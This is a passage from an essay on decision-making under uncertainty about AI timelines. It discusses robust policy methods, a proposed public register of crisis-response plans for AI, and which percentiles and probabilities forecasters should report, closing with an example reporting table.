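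Its practitioners often return to likelihood at the end of an analysis. Lempert and colleagues also studied whether American taxpayers would save money if the government kept backing terrorism insurance. Of 17 uncertain inputs, two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. They plotted which policy was cheaper for each combination of the two. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but almost any other assumption reversed the answer. The chart let members of Congress use their own probabilities, as the 20% break-even weight does for the two experts.

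Some AI researchers want to apply the approach to AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the likeliest one to three. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that people who can't agree on probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. They might also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act. The triggers would be hard to set, since false alarms would make people ignore the system and late alarms would let harm build up. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, so it would also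 decide which dangers were likely enough to prepare for.

Girven reports that RAND has run crisis exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, to prepare for crises rather than to predict them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritize measures that prevent strategic disaster however AGI develops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) came out of a meeting at the US Capitol where participants looked for "no-regrets" actions.

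An action that is cheap and useful in every case can be justified without agreement on dates. But money and officials' time are limited, so even a useful measure displaces another one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Robust methods are most useful for designing plans and finding out how they fail. Choosing between two good plans that compete for the same budget requires a rough estimate of how likely early arrival is.

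### What to report

Forecasters can't know every decision readers will face, so they should publish enough of the distribution for readers to do their own calculations. Ord writes in Forethought's essay that most people would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five, even if the forecaster's range is far wider. For a general audience, he suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

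A reader of Forethought's essay proposed reporting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, because American colleges already report applicants' test scores in a similar way. These percentiles are easy to understand but leave out the part of the distribution that matters in an emergency. In the invented example, the 25th percentile is five years, so readers can't tell from it that there is a 12% chance of arrival within three years. The 10th percentile is 2.7 years, so readers who see it can at least tell that this chance is above 10%.

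A forecast that people may use for decisions should include all of the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The milestone | Automated Coder, with its definition |
| The conditions | Companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with no moratorium |
| The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 2.7, 10 and 37 years |
| Probabilities for decision dates | 12% within 3 years, 25% within 5, 14% after more than 30 |
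| Each expert's curve beside the pool | Within 3 years: early expert 50%, late expert 0.05%, pool 25% |
| The pooling rule and weights | Linear pool with equal weights; the log-odds pool would give 2% |
| The model's output before adjustment | Halstead's simulation gave nearly 90% by January 2035; Halstead published 80% |
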